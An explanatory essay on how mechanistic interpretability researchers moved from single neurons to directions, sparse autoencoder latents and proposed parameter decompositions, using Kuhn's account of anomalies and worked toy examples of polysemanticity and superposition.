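# The anomalies that changed what interpretability researchers treat as the basic unit of a neural network

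## What is a unit of analysis, and when does an observation force a new one?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a trained neural network, as well as its behaviour, to explain how it computes its outputs. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the internal values, which come without labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, hypothesise what each part does, and test that hypothesis. The unit of analysis is the kind of part chosen in the first step. A poor choice undermines the other two steps, because a part that does five unrelated jobs has no short description to test.

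Interpretability researchers have changed their basic unit of analysis several times since about 2012. Early work described single neurons, and later work described directions (weighted combinations of neurons), then the entries of learned dictionaries, then entries that span several layers. One current proposal divides up the weights themselves. Observations that did not fit the unit then in use prompted many of these changes. A network with two neurons can illustrate most of these units.

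### A network with two neurons

Suppose a network receives a text described by two numbers. F is 1 if the text is in French and 0 otherwise; C is 1 if the text is about cooking and 0 otherwise. The first layer has two neurons, and each computes a weighted sum:

a₁ = 2F + C

a₂ = F + 2C

The multipliers are weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every text. The results a₁ and a₂ are activations, which change from text to text. A French article about trains gives the activation vector (2, 1), an English recipe gives (1, 2) and a French recipe gives (3, 3). Neurons in real networks also apply a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. ReLU would change nothing here because none of these numbers are negative.

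Neither neuron stands for French or for cooking alone, since both rise for both, but their two activations together determine whether a text has each feature. For example, ⅔a₁ − ⅓a₂ equals 1 for every French text and 0 for every other, whatever the subject. Such a combination is a direction, and a single neuron is the special case in which all the coefficients but one are zero. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the drawbacks of using directions. A researcher can test every neuron in turn, but not every direction, because there are infinitely many. The coefficients ⅔ and −⅓ are also not part of the network, so researchers have to find them with an added procedure, which can introduce errors of its own.

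Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that neurons are a better candidate for the basic unit in some parts of the network than in others. Inside the blocks called multi-layer perceptrons, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual axes meaningful. In the residual stream, no operation singles out any axis, so there is little reason to expect individual axes to be meaningful. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explains that activations hold information, while weights read it, transform it and write new information further on.

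### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose the two neurons also respond to legal contracts, each with a weight of 2, so that an English contract gives (2, 2). Two numbers now represent three properties, and no fixed set of weighted combinations can recover all three. Researchers call this superposition, where the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. If properties come in degrees, (2, 2) could mean a contract or a text that is somewhat French and somewhat about cooking. When properties seldom occur together, the contract is more likely. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models.

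A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, makes that bet automatically. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes an activation vector h and computes a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero:

z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector as ĥ = W_out z. Each column of W_out is a direction, the columns together form the dictionary, and each entry of the dictionary is a latent, whose activity on a given input is the matching number in z. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the following loss small on average over a great many activations:

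loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of the entries of z, and λ sets how much error to trade for a sparser list. Researchers want few non-zero entries, but Barez and colleagues explain that the count of those entries has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so training by gradients cannot use it and uses the sum instead. They also explain that SAE designers fix the length of each dictionary direction at one because training could otherwise shrink every entry of z and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making z sparser.

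This loss has no term for meaning. The French recipe has an activation of (3, 3), which a dictionary that holds all three true directions can rebuild exactly in two ways. It can use the French and cooking latents, whose activities sum to about 4.47, or the contract latent alone, with an activity of about 4.24. The error is zero both ways, but the penalty is smaller for the contract latent, so the loss is lower when the recipe is represented as a contract. The example is contrived, but in general a dictionary can lower this loss without its latents matching what the input means. Sharkey and colleagues note that a dictionary made large and sparse enough ends up with one latent per data point, so it explains very little even though it rebuilds everything.

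A latent is an entry in a trained dictionary, while a feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents. Only experiments can show whether a given latent matches a feature. The definition of a feature is still loose. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a feature as a scalar function of the input, in practice a direction. Barez and colleagues require a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. Sharkey and colleagues concede that no satisfying formal definition exists.

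### When an observation counts against the unit

An anomaly is a repeatable observation that should not occur if the current unit is right. Recognising one requires first working out what the unit implies. If neurons are the unit, each should respond to one property, or to several with something in common. If SAE latents are the unit, a larger dictionary should keep the old latents and add whatever was missing, a latent should fire wherever its property occurs, and the SAE's reconstruction error should look like noise. An observation that is anomalous under one unit may be expected under another. For example, someone who treats directions as the unit expects neurons that respond to both French and cooking.

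The less precisely a unit is defined, the harder it is to say what it implies. Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, so a defender of latents can often reply that the unit never implied what the observation contradicts. Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones, is a current example. Sharkey and colleagues list it as a limitation of SAEs but note that researchers dispute whether it is a problem.

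Researchers who meet an anomaly can explain it away, patch the method or change the unit. Explaining it away means showing that the observation never conflicted with the current unit, perhaps because a neuron's inputs share a property that nobody had noticed. This is often the right answer, and good work checks for it. Olah and colleagues studied a neuron that fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They generated images to excite it as strongly as possible, and the images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no apparent common property.

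A patch changes the procedure but keeps the unit. For example, the sparsity penalty increases with the size of every activity, so SAEs trained with it produce activities that are too low even when a feature is plainly present, an effect called shrinkage. Barez and colleagues describe several repairs that keep latents as the unit. One is the top-k SAE, which avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of z.

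Changing the unit is far more disruptive than patching the old one. Existing catalogues of described parts lose much of their value, and researchers need new tools. The change seems justified when an anomaly survives both controls and patches, and when the new unit would have led researchers to expect it. No rule determines how many patches are too many, though, and most writers on this question cite Thomas Kuhn.

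### Kuhn's scheme and Sharkey's waves

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described how a research community comes to abandon its basic assumptions. In normal science, researchers share a paradigm, which supplies both the puzzles and the tools for solving them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Thomas Kuhn"). Anomalies are puzzles that researchers fail to solve and begin to worry about. A crisis starts when researchers lose confidence that the paradigm can deal with the anomalies, and a revolution follows if a rival paradigm takes over. Kuhn saw no sharp line between a puzzle and a counterexample. In his account, versions of the paradigm multiply during a crisis until the rules for solving puzzles loosen. Kuhn (1962) also held that X-rays could be discovered only because something first went wrong with normal research, since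 their existence violated the paradigm in which Roentgen and others worked.

One summary of Kuhn's argument, *crisis resolution and scientific revolution*, lists three ways a crisis can end: the community adjusts its paradigm, shelves the problem for later generations, or turns to "extraordinary science", in which people will try anything. Adjustment corresponds to a patch, and a new unit would come from extraordinary science. Interpretability has its own form of shelving: some analyses that trace a computation through SAE latents add "error nodes", which carry along whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Sharkey and colleagues judge these nodes inadequate because they contain everything the latents left out.

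Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher at the company Goodfire, applied Kuhn's scheme to the field in a 2025 post, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, which he labelled vague and partly subjective. He argues that the field has had a paradigm from the start, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of brain-like networks. This inheritance includes the idea that a representation can spread over many neurons and the habit of characterising a neuron by the inputs that excite it most. He sees smaller paradigms within this one, which he calls waves.

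The first wave ran from about 2012 to 2021. It showed that interpretable structure existed, but polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, led to its crisis. The second began in 2022 with a close study of superposition and made the dictionary latent its object of study. By 2025, in Sharkey's view, it was also in crisis. The unsolved anomalies he lists include the lack of a definition of a feature, features that need more than one dimension, latents that split or absorb one another, representations spread over several layers, and mixed results on practical tasks. A third wave might grow out of parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights instead of its activations, though he said explicitly that it was not yet a third wave.

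Sharkey has a stake in this diagnosis because he works on parameter decomposition, which promises to fix most of the anomalies he lists, though other authors report the same anomalies. The shift of consensus that Kuhn's scheme requires has not occurred. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, including Sharkey, 2026) has since decomposed a small language model of 67 million parameters, but a November 2026 survey of the field by Barez and colleagues still builds its account of feature extraction around dictionary learning. Not everyone sees a crisis, either. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, by the researcher agarriga, calls the turn away from SAEs an overcorrection.

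### Has the field ever had a paradigm?

Olah and colleagues thought in 2020 that interpretability did not yet have a paradigm. They found it uncomfortably close to Kuhn's description of a science before its first paradigm, because people agreed neither on what to study nor on how to judge a result. Their essay therefore fits awkwardly in Sharkey's scheme, which takes from it the first wave's central claim, that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. The essay also already identified features with directions and treated the single neuron as the case that was often most convenient, so the field did not simply move from neurons to directions. Four years later, Mueller and colleagues still found little unity in the field, with most studies using their own evaluations.

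A reply under Sharkey's post makes the more modest claim that the field lacks *good* paradigms, which is easier to defend. Researchers plainly share habits, but the theory behind them is weak: superposition is unproven in large models, the definition of a feature is unsettled, and Barez and colleagues treat the assumption that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. Another reply questions whether the third wave would be new, since swapping "parameters" for "activations" in Sharkey's argument gives the current approach. Sharkey answered that some resemblance is to be expected in a method designed to solve the second wave's anomalies. He also grants that the field may well count as pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as part of machine learning rather than neuroscience, so some of the disagreement is about which discipline the field belongs to.

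When a commenter asked what researchers should do differently depending on whether the field already had a paradigm, Sharkey doubted that the answer mattered much for action. It matters more for the history. If the field had a paradigm when researchers found polysemantic neurons, the neurons contradicted a shared expectation, and the years it took to find a remedy need explaining. If it had none, they contradicted only some researchers' working assumption, and what looks like a revolution may have been the field's first real agreement. Defining an anomaly by what the unit implies works in either case, because the implications don't depend on whether the whole community believed in the unit.

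A related disagreement probably matters more in practice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) characterises mechanistic interpretability as a kind of scientific realism, a search for the one true account of a network's algorithm. It also describes growing support for a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation only has to be useful for some task. If no dictionary can reconstruct part of a network's activations, a realist would count that against the unit even if no application suffered, while a pragmatist could ignore it until it caused a practical problem.

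How much weight an anomaly deserves depends on four facts. The first is the signal, meaning what someone measured and how reliably it recurs. The second is when someone first noticed it. This is separate from arguing that it threatens the unit, which sometimes happens years later. The third is which rival explanations were open at the time. The fourth is what settled the matter, which could be new data, a theoretical argument or a toy model (a small network whose true features the researcher chose in advance).

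The same facts are relevant to whether an AI agent, a model that plans and runs experiments over many steps, would have noticed the signal. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (2026), a survey of science done jointly by people and agents, distinguishes solving puzzles, which requires reliable execution, from evaluating anomalies, which requires comparing rival interpretations and keeping a record of disagreements. An agent that solves puzzles well may still be poor at evaluating anomalies.

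## Why did researchers stop treating the single neuron as the unit?

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by collecting the images or texts that activate it most and looking for what they share. If the neuron is the right unit, those examples should have one thing in common, and single neurons should give clearer themes than arbitrary combinations of neurons. Early tests gave conflicting results on whether single neurons give clearer themes. It was clearer that a neuron's top examples don't always have one thing in common, because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

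### Neurons against random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared individual neurons with random combinations of neurons in two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one, AlexNet, for photographs. An image x produces an activation vector φ(x) in a given layer. The usual way to interpret neuron i is to find the images that activate it most, which are those with the largest ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. They replaced eᵢ with a random vector v and found the images with the largest ⟨φ(x), v⟩. The resulting sets of images looked just as coherent. For example, the images selected for one neuron were digits with a diagonal stroke, and those selected for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole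 rather than in individual neurons.

Szegedy and colleagues' evidence was rows of example images, which they judged by eye, without a score. This is a weak test because a trained network gives similar images similar activations, so the top few images along almost any direction will probably resemble one another. They also conceded that one can learn little from the top images about how a neuron or direction behaves on all the others.

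In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues measured how well neurons matched concepts instead of judging it by eye. They assembled images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, for 1,197 concepts such as objects, materials and colours. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these with the regions labelled with each concept. The score was the area where the two overlapped divided by the total area they covered. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, and a layer's interpretability was the number of different concepts its neurons detected.

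They then took a layer of 256 neurons from a version of AlexNet that classifies places, and multiplied its activation vector by a random rotation, so that each new axis was a random mixture of the original neurons. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it and then compute exactly what it did before. But the number of detected concepts fell by 80%, and it declined gradually under partial rotations. If interpretable directions were everywhere, the number should have stayed about the same. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, concluded that deep networks were more interpretable than people had thought.

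The two results conflict less than they seem to. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that excite parts of a network, reported experience consistent with both. Random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than neurons did. The rotation test shows that neurons are more interpretable than random directions, but it doesn't compare them with well-chosen ones. In the earlier example of French and cooking, one well-chosen direction isolated French although neither neuron did.

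The test also could not identify polysemantic neurons. Bau and colleagues noted that one neuron might detect several concepts, but they kept only the label with the highest score. Suppose a neuron's marked regions covered every cat and every car and nothing else, with cats and cars taking up equal areas. Its score for cats would be 0.5, more than twelve times the threshold, and the test would count it as a detector of one concept.

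### From several facets to unrelated meanings

A neuron can respond to very different images and still have one meaning. An output neuron for "grocery store" has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shopfront seen from the car park. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) tried to show these facets separately. They used activation maximisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to raise a neuron's activation. On its own, this method tends to blend the facets into one confused picture, so they sorted the photographs in a class into ten clusters, averaged fifteen photographs from the middle of each, and started the method from each average. For most output neurons, the ten pictures showed different sides of a single concept.

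Some neurons in the hidden layers just before the output were harder to explain. One produced a picture that looked like a turtle crossed with a scuba diver. The photographs that activated it included turtles, divers and sharks, which suggested "something underwater", but also bells, human faces and trucks. Nguyen and colleagues considered that the neuron might combine unrelated concepts, respond to a round outline like a pair of goggles, or be one part of a code spread over many neurons. They tried two methods that trace an activation back to the pixels responsible. One gave maps too noisy to read. The other highlighted the outlines of all these objects, which was consistent with all three explanations, and they left the question open.

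A year later, *Feature Visualization* described a clearer case in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. Neuron 55 of the layer mixed4e (4e:55) responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies. This is the cat-and-car neuron that Olah and colleagues later discussed.

The case against a hidden common property rests mainly on generated images. A photograph that excites a neuron can contain many things unrelated to the neuron's response, whereas a generated image is built by adding things that raise the activation. *Feature Visualization* generated several images for each neuron, using an added term that favours differences between them. This method can reveal a common property when one exists. For example, one neuron at first seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the varied images had no eyes, but the fur texture remained, and the photographs that excited the neuron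 included a spoon with the colour and texture of fur. If cats and cars shared a comparable property, the generated images for 4e:55 should have converged on it, but they did not.

This argument isn't conclusive. Activation maximisation produces meaningless noise unless researchers constrain it, and the reward for variety can add irrelevant details. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, accept that a cat's paw and the front of a car could share some deep similarity, but think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated features.

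### What one weight can mean

Olah and colleagues wanted to describe neurons and also to read the network's algorithms from the weights between them. Polysemantic neurons are a bigger problem for the second goal, because a description can list several meanings. A positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector means that wheels count as evidence for a car. But if each neuron has five meanings, that one weight links every meaning of the first to every meaning of the second, which makes 25 connections. The weight might be positive because wheels suggest cars, and raise the second neuron's response to its other four meanings only as a side effect. Researchers can't tell from the weight which of the 25 connections matter.

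Olah and colleagues found a circuit in InceptionV1 which suggested that the mixing has a function. A neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars. Its incoming weights show that window detectors excite it when they fire in the upper part of the area it covers, and wheel detectors when they fire in the lower part. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over a number of neurons that seem to be mainly dog detectors, rather than going to another car detector.

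In this circuit, the network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them in polysemantic neurons, so the mixing was not the unavoidable result of failing to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues proposed that the arrangement saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, a later layer can recover which of them is present, so the network can store cars without reserving a neuron for them. They called this superposition, and noted that it relies on a space with many dimensions having room for vastly more nearly perpendicular directions than perpendicular ones.

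The circuit is good evidence that the mixing isn't a failure to distinguish cars from dogs. It is weaker evidence that the mixing happens because it saves neurons. To test that, a researcher would have to vary how scarce neurons are and check whether the mixing changes, which is impossible with one circuit in one finished network.

### A worse problem in language models

Researchers studying vision models could still regard polysemantic neurons as exceptions. Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons and believed that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, was understandable. Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, found language models much harder to understand. For each neuron, they looked at text snippets that strongly excited it, typically 20, and asked whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.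 Only about 35% of neurons in ordinary transformers passed. They had made very little progress on the first multi-layer perceptron despite considerable effort. The two judgements are not directly comparable, because the one about vision models followed long study and the one about language models took a minute or two per neuron, but they suggest a large difference between the two kinds of model.

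Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues later examined the mixing in more detail in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They used sparse probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from at most k neurons. Setting k = 1 identifies the single most informative neuron. They applied the probes to over 100 properties in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included 21 compound terms, such as "social security", that mean something different from their separate words.

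For each two-word term, researchers found many neurons that seemed to detect it almost perfectly, firing on the whole term but not on either word in other contexts. On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The usual method of reading only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly would have missed this. Across 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of that neuron's top 20 examples came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher who read only those would have concluded that it responded specifically to German.

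The network can still recognise the terms by combining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on other things, in some cases more strongly, but the three have few other triggers in common. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination observed. A sum of neurons is a direction, and this one has a clear meaning that none of its neurons has alone.

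A probe can need several neurons to detect something even without superposition. For example, a probe for "athlete" might need several because the network has one neuron for each sport. But then only one of them would fire for a given athlete, whereas the three neurons for "social security" fire together.

Some neurons in these models are less mixed. Weight statistics suggested that superposition is heaviest in the first quarter of the layers. In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to serve one purpose, including one that fired on the word "return" only in code written in Go. Switching off a neuron for French in the smallest model raised the model's prediction loss on French text by 8% and had little effect on other text. They avoided calling these neurons pure, because ruling out a very rare second meaning would require searching billions of tokens.

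### Repairing the neuron or replacing it

One response was to keep the neuron as the unit and change the network. Elhage and colleagues thought it would be easier to prevent superposition during training than to untangle it afterwards. They replaced the usual nonlinear function with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its share leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) roughly the same, because the activation is concentrated in one neuron. An activation spread over four neurons shrinks, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This should encourage training to put each feature on its own neuron.

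The SoLU activation function made neurons much easier to interpret, but models that used it performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, which rescales the whole activation vector to a standard size, restored the lost performance. Elhage and colleagues then compared 600 neurons from models with and without SoLU, without knowing which model each neuron came from. SoLU raised the share of neurons that passed a quick interpretability test from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers and 50 billion parameters.

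The researchers came to suspect that LayerNorm also undid part of SoLU's effect. When SoLU shrinks a feature because it is spread over many neurons, LayerNorm's rescaling can restore it. One of them tested this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", by sorting about a thousand text examples from before and after the rescaling. After the rescaling, the neuron's weak activations were much more often unrelated to either word. The test covered only one neuron, and the researcher knew which examples came from before the rescaling and which from after. Still, the result is what one would expect if features that didn't line up with neurons had survived in the small activations, where a researcher who looks only at strong ones would miss them.

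Performance fell when the design suppressed spread-out features and recovered when those features could return. Elhage and colleagues considered this the first real evidence for superposition over rival explanations, though it was only circumstantial. LayerNorm may also have contributed to the recovery by making training easier, which is why they had added it. They later lost confidence in their quick test because a neuron that has one meaning when it fires strongly may have others when it fires weakly.

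In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing the neuron as the basic unit, but doubted that directions should take its place. When they scaled up the activations that a photograph of a cougar produced in InceptionV1, the network classified it as a cheetah. Scaling lengthens the activation vector without changing its direction, so if direction carried the meaning, it should have changed only how strongly the feature was present.

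Black and colleagues proposed dividing the activation space into regions instead. A ReLU neuron is on at one side of a boundary and off at the other, so two neurons divide the space into up to four regions. Within a region no neuron switches on or off, so the rest of the network acts as a single linear map plus a constant. Each region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and they suggested that a feature might be a group of neighbouring polytopes that the network transforms in similar ways.

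Their tests gave this only modest support:

- Most clusters of nearby activations had a single meaning. This is not specific to polytopes, since a network that computes a fairly smooth function will treat nearby points alike.
- In a trained network, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small, but it did not appear in an untrained network.
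- They expected the predicted class to change where boundaries were dense. Instead, boundaries crowded together as they scaled an activation down towards zero, while the class also changed when they scaled it up, where boundaries were sparse.

Black and colleagues also extracted directions with a standard factorisation method and found that most kept a single meaning across regions, which supports treating directions as the unit. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the researchers were not sure the gains from using polytopes justified dealing with so many.

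### Why the change took a decade

The unit changed in October 2023, when Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder in *Towards Monosemanticity* to break a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. Szegedy and colleagues had compared neurons with random directions ten years earlier, and *Feature Visualization* had concluded six years earlier that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units". According to the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geoffrey Hinton discussed possible causes of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, as early as the 1980s, though mostly in theory.

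Researchers knew about polysemantic neurons before they stopped treating the neuron as the unit. Elhage and colleagues recall that these neurons were widely known before they had a name, but that people generally found them uninteresting. Many researchers were still arguing about whether neurons meant anything. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cited the finding that neurons match concepts better than random directions do, and *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) still concluded that studying neurons one by one yields insight. Researchers arguing that neurons were meaningful could point to one that detected lamps and easily set aside one that responded to both cats and cars.

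The lack of an alternative probably mattered more. When Chris Olah and his coauthors raised doubts about neurons in *Feature Visualization* in 2017, they admitted that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful ones existed. Olah later worked on the 2020 essay that described the car circuit and, in 2022, on *Softmax Linear Units*, which redesigned networks so that the neuron could remain the unit.

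Some of the tools already existed. Neuroscientists had long used sparse coding, which describes each input with a few elements from a larger set, and researchers had applied matrix factorisation to the activations of vision models. But researchers normally used factorisation to find fewer components than there are neurons, and they had little reason to look for more until they took superposition seriously.

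Polysemantic neurons were also harder to avoid in language models than in InceptionV1, where researchers could skip them and still trace circuits through the other neurons. About two-thirds of neurons in ordinary language models failed even a quick test of interpretability, and researchers could find almost nothing interpretable in the first multi-layer perceptron to start from.

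## How did a toy model turn mixed neurons into a theory?

The car circuit in InceptionV1 suggested that networks mix features to save neurons, but nobody could test this by varying the conditions inside a network that was already trained. For *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough that they could vary those conditions. They also chose the features themselves, so they could see exactly where each one was represented.

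### The set-up

The input is a list x of n numbers, and each number is one feature. Feature i is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze this list into a shorter one of m numbers and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction along which h stores feature i. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out, and b adds a constant to each output. Training minimises this loss, summed over all the inputs:

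L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ stands for how much a real network would gain from representing feature i. Elhage and colleagues made the features rare, unequal in importance and more numerous than the dimensions because they believed features in real networks have these properties. Few words in a large body of text refer to Martin Luther King, for example.

As a control, they trained the same network without the ReLU. Its loss behaves roughly like the sum of two terms:

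Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first term falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, which appears whenever two directions are not perpendicular, because one feature then looks like a small amount of the other. A space of m dimensions fits only m perpendicular directions, and in the linear network the benefit of representing an extra feature never exceeds the interference it causes. The linear network therefore stores the m most important features and leaves out the rest, however sparse they are.

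The ReLU removes some of the interference between features. Suppose only one feature is active and a second feature's direction points partly the opposite way. The second output falls below zero and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct because the second feature is inactive. A negative bias can handle small positive interference by pulling it below zero before the ReLU is applied.

### Two features in one dimension

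The smallest case, with two equally important features x₁ and x₂ and a single dimension, is easy to work out by hand. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, and when active, its value is uniform on [0, 1].

The network can store x₁ alone, with W = (1, 0). It then rebuilds x₁ perfectly and does best by always guessing the mean of x₂, which is p/2. The expected cost is the variance of x₂:

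E[x₂²] − E[x₂]² = p/3 − p²/4

Alternatively, it can store both features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and is reproduced exactly, as is (0, 0.8). Errors occur only when both features are active. For example, (0.8, 0.3) gives h = 0.5 and the outputs (0.5, 0), so each output is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two input values. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6. Both outputs have this error, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected total squared error is 2 × 1/6 × p² = p²/3.

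Storing both features gives a lower loss than storing one when p, the probability that each feature occurs, is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.0033 for storing both and 0.031 for storing one. At p = 0.9, it is 0.27 for storing both and about 0.098 for storing one. The size of the network and the importance of the features don't change, so the better choice depends only on how often the features occur.

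Without the ReLU, the input (0.8, 0) would give the outputs (0.8, −0.8). Even with the best bias, storing two features in opposite directions would then give exactly twice the loss of storing only one, at every p.

A third arrangement, W = (1/√2, 1/√2), points both features the same way, so each output is the average of the two. Its loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for storing one feature. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for networks without a bias. Such a network cannot output the mean of a feature it does not store, so storing one feature gives a loss of p/3, which is higher than the loss from blending the two. McGrath found that this "confused feature" solution has the lowest loss when both features are common and important. Elhage and colleagues had not realised that it could occur with uncorrelated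 features.

### Sharp changes and regular shapes

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this two-feature problem while varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The networks either ignored that feature, gave it the dimension to itself or stored it in superposition. The boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp, and the researchers called the switch a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. Such a switch happens when the loss curves of two arrangements cross, as they do at p = 4/7 in the worked example. McGrath's solution showed that part of the boundary is gradual, because the best weights can also shift smoothly as sparsity changes.

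Larger networks behaved similarly. With 20 features in five dimensions, and each feature 30% less important than the one before, the network stored only the five most important when features were always active. As the features became rarer, it began to store less important ones in opposite pairs, and eventually all the features it stored were in superposition.

The geometry was a surprise. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store 400 identical features in 30 dimensions and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

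Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. A feature perpendicular to all the others has D = 1, and each member of an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The values clustered at a few fractions that correspond to geometric arrangements of the features: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle and 2/5 for a pentagon. Minimising interference is much like placing charges on a sphere as far apart as possible, which also produces regular shapes. The researchers thought some of this looked "too elegant to be true" and might well be specific to the toy model.

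Correlations between features distorted the shapes, and this effect may be more relevant to real networks. Features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, while those that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. This fits the car circuit, where the network mixed cars and dogs in the same neurons, since the two rarely appear in the same place.

### From directions back to neurons

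The toy model so far can't show how individual neurons represent features, because rotating h and W together leaves the outputs unchanged, so no axis of h is special. Elhage and colleagues therefore built a second kind of network, with a ReLU on the hidden layer, and trained it to compute absolute values. A network needs two neurons to do this cleanly for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They gave the network 100 features but only 40 neurons.

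When the features were always active, every neuron represented a single feature. Some mixed neurons appeared when features were active 10% of the time, and at 0.1% all the neurons were highly mixed. In between, the same network contained both kinds, and the purer neurons tended to represent the most important features. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, so their strongest activations would suggest a single meaning, as *Softmax Linear Units* had found in language models.

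The toy model gave researchers a single explanation for several observations. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, which detect more specific and therefore rarer things. The neurons in a language model's first multi-layer perceptron are extremely mixed, as the theory would predict if that layer separates rare cases such as the English and German uses of "die". But researchers knew these facts before they had the toy model, so the facts support the theory less strongly than a successful prediction would have.

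### What the toy model took for granted

The main experiments assumed that features are sparse, independent and stored along directions. The equation h = Wx makes every feature a direction, so the last assumption is built into the model. The loss also rewards the network for recovering each feature separately, whereas a language model is trained only to predict text. Elhage and colleagues thought of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

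The results show that superposition can arise in ordinary training, but not how much of it real networks have, because nobody knows how sparse or important their features are. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would generalise and listed a statistical test for superposition among the open problems.

Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and the non-profit Redwood Research independently reproduced the basic results in the toy setting. The Redwood team also found that the phase diagram looked quite different with other activation functions. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), they analysed a variant in which features share neurons only when giving more capacity to any of them would reduce the loss by the same amount.

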